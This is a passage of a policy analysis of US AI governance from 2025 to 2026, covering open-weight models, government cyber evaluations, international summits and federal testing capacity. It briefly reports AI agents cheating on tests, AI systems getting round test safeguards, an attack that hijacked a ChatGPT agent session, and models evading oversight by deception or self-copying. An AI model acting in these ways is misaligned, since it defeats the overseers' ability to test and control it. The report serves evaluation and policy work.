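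The Action Plan moved from the second policy towards the third. There were no restrictions to repeal, but the plan dropped the suggestion that some might come later. Much of the monitoring continued, since CAISI kept testing Chinese open models. The revoked reporting duty would have added little to this monitoring. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained its largest open model with 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of Biden's reporting threshold.

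Official enthusiasm for open-weight models was uneven by 2026. In July the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told reporters that the president's vision depended on "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem", Semafor reported. But in August the White House left open-weight AI off its list of 15 critical technologies (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies published a letter against "premature restrictions", which they said would drive users to Chinese models (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*).

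The government favoured open models most clearly on August 4, when the White House showed companies its process for voluntary testing before release. The process exempted American open-weight models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. This is backwards from a safety standpoint, because early testing is most useful for a model that its developer cannot withdraw. Officials said at the same meeting that they might extend the process to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

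### What American companies released

OpenAI decided to release its gpt-oss models months before the Action Plan, and DeepSeek probably had more to do with that decision than the White House did. On January 31, 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had been on the wrong side of history on open source, and on March 31 he announced that an open-weight model was coming. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on August 5, thirteen days after the plan. At the launch, Altman spoke of an open "AI stack" made in the United States and based on democratic values, which is close to the plan's language.

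Meta, however, became less open. It had been the leading American publisher of open weights, and released Llama 4's weights in April 2025. On July 30, a week after the plan, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, Meta's main model of April 2026, as available only through the company's own service.

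Other American companies filled part of the gap. Google DeepMind released Gemma 4, which is far smaller than its closed flagships, in April 2026. The start-up Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, in July. Tunguz (2026) mentions Inkling alongside a series of larger Chinese releases. Amazon released Ergo on December 1 and pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models.

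Amazon's pitch fits the Action Plan best. But a company whose models trail the leaders also has a commercial reason to give one away, because it loses few sales and may win customers for its data centres.

Chinese developers led in open-weight models throughout. Epoch AI's general capability index, which combines many tests, shows this lead up to spring 2026.

| Release | Model | Developer | Weights | Index |
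|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B | Alibaba (China) | Open | 145.8 |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | Open | 140.8 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | Closed | 150.0 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | Open | 146.5 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot (China) | Open | 151.6 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI (US) | Closed | 159.4 |

The uncertainty is several points either way, so gpt-oss-120b may not really have been weaker than Qwen3-235B, but it was clearly not a breakthrough for open models.

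Chinese companies did not need Washington's encouragement to publish weights, but they may have relied on American models to train their own. US officials accuse them of large-scale *distillation*, training a model on another model's answers. In October 2026, Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distill Claude, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). If the accusation is right, the progress of Chinese open models depends partly on the progress of America's closed models, and little on American open-weight policy.

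### How far open models lag

Epoch AI's most recent general estimate, from May 2026, is that open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. CAISI uses different tests and finds longer lags. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. CAISI (2026) then found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model released six months earlier.

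Both national institutes have looked closely at hacking, as has Epoch AI.

| Who measured | Published | Open models | Lag in hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026, from 2025 tests | Releases of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

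The tests differ, so the last figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, does not necessarily mean that the gap widened again. All these lags are measured from the closed model's public release. Companies have stronger models in-house before then, so open models are further behind the true frontier than the lags indicate. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), closed models also tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores, which suggests that the tests understate the gap.

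According to AISI, the lag between the best closed models and open-weight models gives defenders with access to the closed models some time to prepare before anyone can have the same abilities without safeguards.

### Tests of what open models can do

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even these versions did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss seemed to slightly increase what was possible in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

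OpenAI's test is the right kind because it measures what other people could do with the weights instead of how the model behaves at release. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and attackers will have years to improve on its efforts.

The government evaluations of Chinese models are independent, though they tested the models more or less as released. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. AISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro through simulated attacks, and the models' safeguards did little to prevent them. The cost of an attack may matter as much as the model's skill. A full-length attempt on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

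In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results four days before its weights were due. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests:

- In the first, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code it liked. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, managed it on 20 of the 41 on average.
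- In the second, models attacked a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take an expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

The network had no defenders, so the second result applies only to small, poorly protected targets. The first result looked reassuring for about three weeks, until Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the browser benchmark, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5 (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

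Much less is public about biology, which may be the greater danger. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Claude Opus 4, one of these models, scored 143.4 on Epoch AI's general index, slightly below Qwen3-235B, which Alibaba released two months later for anyone to modify. A general index is weak evidence of ability in biology, but with scores this close, the absence of thorough public tests of Chinese models in this field is hard to excuse.

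The most detailed proposal for managing these risks is the November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues, who work at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and at Z.ai itself. They recommend judging an open model by the most that a well-resourced group could get it to do, and treating it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They sort models into three zones: green for full release, yellow for restricted or staged release, and red for no release.

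Under the framework, developers should test an open model most intensively when it surpasses the best closed models, and only lightly when it is well behind them. This rule is open to question because closed models have safeguards that their developers control. An open model well behind the closed frontier can still be the first to offer some dangerous ability without those safeguards, and it would get the lightest testing.

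### The marginal-risk argument

Applied to American policy, the argument for open weights runs:

1. Anyone who might misuse an American open model can already download a Chinese one that is at least as capable.
2. The Chinese model would serve the purpose as well.
3. The American release does not make later models more dangerous.
4. Therefore the American release adds little risk.

The first premise has mostly been true since the Action Plan. Qwen3-235B came out eleven days before gpt-oss-120b, and the weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were public months before Ergo's. But the premise has to hold for each kind of danger separately, and OpenAI's study found a possible small exception in biology.

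The second premise is weaker. Tse and colleagues think well-resourced groups pose most of the risk from the largest open models, because those models need expensive hardware and people who know how to run it. But OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b, which has half as many parameters as Qwen3-235B, to run on a single high-end chip. For a small group with little money, it should be compared with other models the group could run privately, so a compact American model can add risk there even if a bigger Chinese one is better.

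The third premise is the hardest to defend over time. Other developers can study an open release and build on it, and each developer can cite the previous release as proof that its own adds little danger. If ten releases in a row each raise the danger by 3%, each increase looks negligible, but together they raise it by about 34%. A single government cannot stop this process while others allow it, which is the best reason to think American restrictions would have achieved little in 2025 and 2026.

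So far, the Action Plan's support for open models has probably had very little effect on catastrophic risk. Few models were released because of it, and none of those led the field.

### If American models led the open field

The first premise could stop being true. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding difficulties first, and the Action Plan's stated aim was for America to have the leading open models. If the plan succeeded, no comparable Chinese model would exist when an American one was released.

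The added risk would then depend on how long a comparable Chinese model would have taken to appear. In the nine months from July 2025 to April 2026, the top score among Chinese open models in the table rose by about six points on Epoch AI's index. At that pace, releasing an American open model two points ahead would make its abilities freely available about three months sooner than otherwise.

In the extreme case, a leading developer would immediately publish the weights of each new top model, removing the whole lag of about four months. In the earlier illustration, the hazard climbed steadily to 2% a year over a decade. If a quarter of that hazard came from misuse of open models and arrived four months sooner, the ten-year chance of catastrophe would rise by about 0.15 percentage points. This is similar to the estimated effect of speeding up frontier development by three to six weeks. The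 increase could be larger if Chinese developers used the American weights to advance faster.

No leading American developer shows any sign of releasing an open-weight model that leads the field, since each earns its money by selling access to its models. Such a release is more likely to come from an American company slightly behind them, such as Meta or Amazon. Under the rules in place in August 2026, that company could have released the model without first offering the government a chance to test it.

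## The Paris summit and international safety coordination

Only an agreement between governments could set limits for every leading developer, whether its models are open or closed. The AI safety summits began at Bletchley in 2023, and some participants hoped the meetings would lead to common limits. Critics of the turn to AI opportunity often blame the Paris summit of February 2025 for ending that process.

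### What governments had agreed before Paris

The Bletchley Declaration committed its signatories to little beyond further discussion. But the governments at Bletchley also asked for a regular scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, agreed to lead it.

Governments went further at Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose "severe risks" without safeguards, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Their two examples were a model that could meaningfully help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons and one that could evade human oversight through deception or by copying itself. Ministers wanted proposals ready for discussion at the French summit. China took part in the talks but did not sign.

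This was the closest the summits came to a common limit, but it still fell short of one. The ministers had promised to work on proposals but had not committed to adopting them. If a model crossed a threshold, they promised only to work with companies on safeguards.

The companies' promises at Seoul were more specific. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable and publish details before the French summit. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. But each company chose its own level, so there would be no common limit.

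Sixteen companies signed at first, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute later counted 20 signatories. Based on the dates on the documents, about half of the 20 had published a safety framework by the end of the Paris summit, several of them in the week before it. Only one or two more published one later in 2025, so most of those that missed the deadline had still not published by the end of the year.

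Government testers had also begun to work together. In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) launched in San Francisco with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Commission and Japan, but not China. The members planned to share research, test models jointly, agree on how to interpret the results and help other countries take part. The United States was the first chair. For the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 to find out why their results differed. Late that year the American and British institutes also jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

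None of these arrangements was legally binding. By February 2025 the scientific report and the joint tests were working, about half the companies had kept their promise, and the governments had not set their thresholds.

### The Paris summit

France hosted the AI Action Summit on February 10 and 11, 2025, with India as co-chair. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a marked change from the two earlier summits, which had concentrated on safety. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and encourage countries to adopt AI. Governments and companies defined no "red lines" for AI at the summit, although TVC News recalled that they had expected to do so there.

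Vance's speech is the best-known event of the summit. He said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" and made four promises: American AI would remain the world's standard, excessive regulation would not kill the industry, AI would stay free of ideological bias, and it would create jobs for American workers. He added that safety concerns would not all be abandoned, but argued that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should check whether the rules would protect the public or the company.

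The closing statement had little to do with catastrophic risk. Its signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" (DW, 2025). Fifty-eight countries signed it, including China, France and India (The Brussels Times, *Paris Summit*, 2025). They called for a global dialogue on governance, warned against market concentration, and set up an observatory for AI's energy use.

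Britain declined to sign the summit statement because it did not go far enough on national security, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Context that the refusal reflected American priorities, and that Britain seemed to be signalling that it no longer saw bias and discrimination as a priority. The two explanations are compatible, since the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a few days later.

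The Paris statement regulated nothing, so Vance's complaint about excessive regulation is a poor explanation for the American refusal to sign it. The Deccan Herald opinion piece *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* made this point at the time and called the statement's goals hazy. Trump's officials probably found the passages on inclusion and sustainability harder to accept. Signing would not have committed the United States to testing a model or limiting a risk.

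France had chosen the summit's theme and made safety less central well before Trump's election. Britain was already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" in its press release of May 22, 2024, which announced the ministers' work on thresholds. Vance later made the change more obvious and more hostile.

### The scientific report and the institutes' network

After the summit, Bengio's team continued work on the scientific report, which had first appeared in January 2025. They published two short updates that autumn and a second edition in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and Britain's AI Security Institute still helped to run the secretariat. It covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out subjects such as copyright and bias, which the first edition had covered. In this case, safety diplomacy focused more on catastrophic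 risk after Paris.

American support did weaken. The second edition lists about thirty countries and organisations that nominated advisers. China is among them, but the United States, which nominated an adviser for the first edition, is not. American academics still contributed. The US government's absence matters because most of the developers whose models the report assesses are American, and it is best placed to act on the findings.

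The report was also not meant to set limits. It makes no policy recommendations, and the governments that nominate advisers do not have to endorse it. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian technology minister, wrote in a foreword that global frameworks for managing AI risk were "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks. This helps to explain why thresholds were hard to agree on, regardless of the US government's position.

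The network of AI safety institutes changed more visibly. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reported. Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. All ten members stayed, including the United States.

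The network still tested models. In its third joint exercise, in July 2025, nine of the ten members tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and whether they had cybersecurity weaknesses. Only the United States did not take part. But the American and British institutes, the most experienced pair of testers, were still cooperating a year later, when they jointly assessed the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

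Members met again in Seoul in the summer of 2026 and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance covers how to choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities, record the results and make them comparable. The network built on a document from NIST, so American work was still shaping the methods. The guidance should make it easier to compare findings between institutes, but it does not define what level of ability is too dangerous.

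### Declarations after Paris

In February 2026 India hosted the next summit in the series, the "AI Impact Summit". The United States endorsed the closing declaration this time, as did China, but the declaration dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI and set no risk thresholds.

Interest in limits revived later that year, mostly outside the summit series. At the G7 meeting in Evian in June, Macron urged the wealthy democracies to regulate advanced AI together, WGAU (2026) reported. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing", according to SecurityWeek. Washington's order barring foreigners from Anthropic's newest models dominated the news that week and gave allies a practical reason to worry about depending on American decisions.

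| Date | Agreement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds | Signed | Took part, did not sign |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Declined | Signed |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Signed | Signed |
| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Did not sign | Did not sign |
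| November 2026 | Paris Call | Took part, did not sign | Did not sign |

The September call was the most ambitious. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries and the European Commission behind it. Their leaders asked for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They also wanted UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to recent cases of AI systems getting round test safeguards and into real-world systems. Germany, Canada and Singapore signed, but Britain was not on the original list.

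Macron then brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on November 9, many of them by video. Six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the resulting Paris Call that day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). By the next day, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but that the United States, Google and Meta did not sign.

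The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, including for loss of control. They also promised to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and warn one another about serious incidents. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. They also promised to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them much room to refuse. The text has no deadlines or common risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

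The signatories named the Seoul company commitments and the Evian meeting among the earlier efforts that had laid the groundwork. They did not mention the 2025 Paris summit, although France had hosted both that summit and the Evian meeting. The omission supports the view that the 2025 summit added little on safety.

The UN also became more active. In September, Secretary-General António Guterres warned that voluntary pauses that nobody can verify would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On November 23, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, he asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for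 oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant "common baselines" for frontier systems (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

Guterres can only propose a framework, and because his term ends on December 31, 2026, his successor will have to pursue it. American resistance is a bigger obstacle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. A year later Trump brought leading executives together to sign an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly about self-regulation.

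### China's proposals

The Biden administration had begun limited talks with Beijing about AI risks. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. By late 2026 the two governments' public exchanges about AI were mostly about chips.

China has meanwhile presented itself as the advocate of international cooperation. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. The proposal was obviously useful to China diplomatically, whatever its officials thought about catastrophic risk.

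A more detailed plan came from researchers in November 2026. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, led a report for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-based organisation. Ó hÉigeartaigh is the Cambridge researcher who had warned about American policy in early 2025. The contributors come from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, among others, but from none of the leading American developers. They recommend that countries coordinate in five areas:

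- safety evaluations whose results can be compared and reviewed;
- verification that developers have kept their commitments;
- incident reporting and joint responses;
- arrangements for agents and open models, with responsibility traceable to someone;
- help for countries that lack the tools or expertise.

For harms that might be widespread and irreversible, the Chinese-led report recommends tests before deployment, capability thresholds set in advance, and a way to shut the system down. Ministers discussed similar measures at Seoul, but China did not sign their statement. The recommendations are also close to those in the Paris Call, though the report puts more weight on verification.

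Qiao and colleagues also assessed how well 24 countries were prepared, using 22 indicators. Most had suitable institutions, but fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. That gap would hamper any agreement, since governments cannot warn one another about events they never hear of. The report does not state Chinese government policy, and it proposes no numerical limits or timetable. It suggests that Chinese and Western specialists largely agree on how coordination should work, so disagreement about methods is probably not what divides their governments.

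### Whether Paris broke a process heading for common limits

The argument that the 2025 turn to opportunity changed the trajectory of catastrophic risk rests on the loss of momentum and of American leadership. Ministers had set themselves a task and a deadline, but the summits dropped both after Paris. A large group of leaders did not discuss capability thresholds again until September 2026. By then the United States had given up the chair of the institutes' network and was not on the list of countries advising on the scientific report. An agreement without the United States would not bind most of the companies that matter.

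If competitors had accepted a shared threshold and someone could have verified compliance, Anthropic and OpenAI might also have had less need for their clauses about careless rivals.

But the Paris summit could do little damage to the process, which had not got far. The governments had drafted no thresholds, China had not joined the plan to write them, and even finished thresholds would have been voluntary. Host governments were already losing interest in safety when France renamed its summit in 2024. The agenda in Paris would have been the same even if the US vice president had come from an administration that still favoured EO 14110.

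The technical work mostly survived, which is somewhat reassuring because limits are useless without tests that different countries trust. But the technical work does not replace the political work, and nobody can say how many months of negotiation were lost.

The turn probably did most of its damage after Paris, by keeping the United States out of later efforts. If the American government had spent two years working on thresholds, it could have offered a draft when incidents in the summer of 2026 frightened other governments into action. Instead, its officials attended the November discussion and left without signing.

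To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose that without the turn, governments would have had a one-in-five chance of agreeing on common limits by the end of 2026, and that such limits would have lowered the hazard rate by 5% over the following decade. Losing that chance is equivalent to raising the hazard rate by 1%, which adds about 0.1 percentage points to a ten-year risk of roughly 10%. If governments agree on the same limits in 2027 or 2028 instead, most of that loss disappears. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to put AI at the top of the agenda and work on international standards, according to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026).

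## Federal expertise lost in 2025 and rebuilt in 2026

Any limit on frontier models, whether a national law or a treaty, needs officials who can find out what a model can do and agree on a response. Some critics think the turn's lasting harm was a shortage of such people. Hiring specialists and building good tests takes much longer than signing a new presidential order. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary from October, called for the government to start rebuilding its expertise immediately.

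This kind of readiness, or *institutional preparedness*, has five parts:

- staff who understand frontier models;
- test methods that still work on the newest ones;
- secure access to models, ideally before release;
- legal authority to demand information or to act;
- a practised way to decide, so that officials know who does what when a test goes badly.

Skilled testers can do little without access to the model, and their findings are wasted if no official knows whose job it is to act on them.

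### Staff, money and mission

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in early February 2025. The American delegation to the Paris summit a few days later included none of the institute's staff. In March NIST dismissed 73 recently hired employees, far fewer than the roughly 500 that news reports had predicted, and the institute survived.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps power companies, hospitals and other essential services defend their networks, lost about a third of its roughly 3,300 employees during 2025, far more people than NIST lost. CISA would be central to the response if someone used a frontier model to attack the power grid, though it does not lead the testing of these models.

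The Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and gave it a new mission as industry's main contact in government. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the staff concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and help protect American technology from burdensome foreign regulation. The risks it names do not include loss of control. On March 27, 2026, NIST (2026) presented CAISI's five focus areas to an advisory committee: adoption of AI at home, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

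CAISI's work changed less than its mission. To test whether attackers could hijack AI agents, its staff built a copy of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files. They also wrote a program that generates attacks on a model, keeps the ones that work best and varies them again. They published research on how agents cheat on tests, which is relevant to loss of control, and led a taskforce on AI testing that includes the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon and the Department of Energy.

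CAISI kept its access to models too. Companies that signed agreements with it waived the terms of service that normally forbid attacks on a model's safeguards. In 2025, CAISI used this access to find two flaws in ChatGPT agent that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The news site FedScoop reported in July that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. The 2025 turn therefore did not cut the institute's budget, which was already small under Biden, though he had asked Congress for much more. Without the turn, the institute might have grown as models improved, but Congress would still have had to agree.

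The institute has also never had the legal power to compel a company to hand over a model. After the revocation, the Commerce Department chose not to use its own power to demand information about AI.

### The British institute

Britain offers the best guide to what the American institute, CAISI, could have become. Both governments embraced AI opportunity in early 2025 and took "safety" out of their institutes' names, but the British government spent far more. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts CAISI's allocation at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The funding ratios probably differ because the first starts from CAISI's allocation of $10 million and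 the second from an operating budget of $15 million, the figure given by the think tank IFP. Both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI shares some of its findings confidentially, so these reports may understate its work. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and the British institute reported testing more than 30 models by the end of 2025, but these totals don't measure how thorough the tests were.

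Like its American counterpart, the British institute has no regulatory powers, so money and staff alone can make testing much better. But Britain was already outspending the United States in 2023, so the 2025 turn cannot have caused most of the gap.

Closing the gap would not cost much. IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Action Plan. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up secure computing facilities. The idea has Republican support. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wrote in June that the capacity to evaluate frontier AI would "only become more critical" (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). In July, Jay Obernolte offered an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million.

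### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on April 7, 2026, and at first gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A prepared government would have planned for this kind of event. That same month, the government hired a new director for CAISI and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November CAISI still had no permanent head, and the director of NIST was doing both jobs.

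The White House prepared an order on AI and cybersecurity and invited the leaders of five companies to see Trump sign it on May 21. He called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), a Lawfare article by two law professors, reports that David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, had telephoned the president that morning without telling other officials. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

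The leaked draft was mostly about the government's own defences. Trump would have told CISA to strengthen federal networks, and the Treasury to run a clearinghouse where companies and officials could work together to fix software flaws. Developers could also have chosen to give the government and "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, access to a powerful model up to 90 days before its release.

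Trump signed a similar order, EO 14409, twelve days later. The main change was a shorter review window, cut from 90 days to 30. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) also describes the clause ruling out mandatory licensing as new, but Frazier and Rozenshtein had already quoted it from the draft.

### The new order and the revoked one

Both orders dealt with advance information about frontier models, but in very different ways.

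| | Reporting duty in EO 14110 (2023) | EO 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for biological models | Those that cross a classified threshold for hacking ability |
| Large computing clusters | Owners had to report them | Not covered |
| When | While a company plans or trains a model | Up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it |
| What officials get | Written answers and test results | The model itself |
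| Risks | Biological weapons, hacking, influence on events, self-replication | Hacking |
| Compulsion | Compulsory, with penalties for refusing | Voluntary |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

EO 14409 is the stronger of the two when a company cooperates. Officials who have the model can run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's, and a threshold based on ability covers capable models that took little computation to train. The order has no effect on a company that declines. It also applies only after a model has been trained, and possibly after months of internal use.

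The order's narrow range of risks matters more for catastrophe, because a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. CAISI tests for biological and chemical dangers under separate agreements, but those are also voluntary. The rules shown to companies in August also exempted American open-weight models.

A Just Security article defends the focus on hacking because testers can check fairly objectively whether a model has exploited a flaw, whereas nobody has an equally clear test for whether a model can help with a biological weapon. It objects that Trump built the foundations of a workable mandatory review and then made it optional, so the review cannot bind a reckless developer or one that changes its mind. The objection is right about reckless developers, but a good hacking benchmark would not help with the dangers that are hardest to measure.

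The order puts the NSA in charge of the benchmark, and the agency's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that nobody outside the agency can catch mistakes, and that companies cannot tell how to qualify as trusted partners because the criteria are not public. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. It also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for partners.

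### The case against formal review

Sacks reportedly warned Trump that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American companies and let China take the lead. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favoured the draft, concede that a company that waits 90 days ships later than one that doesn't, that a secret benchmark lets officials favour some companies over others, and that organisations left out of the trusted group may be less prepared for new attacks.

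They also doubt that CAISI could handle the workload. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, CAISI would have six models under review at once if each review took 90 days, and two if each took 30. CAISI's budget may have made the 30-day review the only realistic option.

But the government can still intervene after cancelling a formal process. Frazier and Rozenshtein predicted on May 26 that without one, officials would improvise a response to a dangerous model under pressure. Seventeen days later, the government imposed its export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Trump had signed EO 14409 by then, but his officials had not worked out how the review would operate.

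### The secret framework and the accord

Officials finished the rules for the voluntary process by their August 1 deadline (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026) but had not published them by September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). By then Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued to obtain them (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). The government sent it 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out, according to the AI researcher Gary Marcus (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

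Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train models to pass them. That reason does not apply to the procedure, which states, hospitals and smaller companies must see before they can rehearse their part in it.

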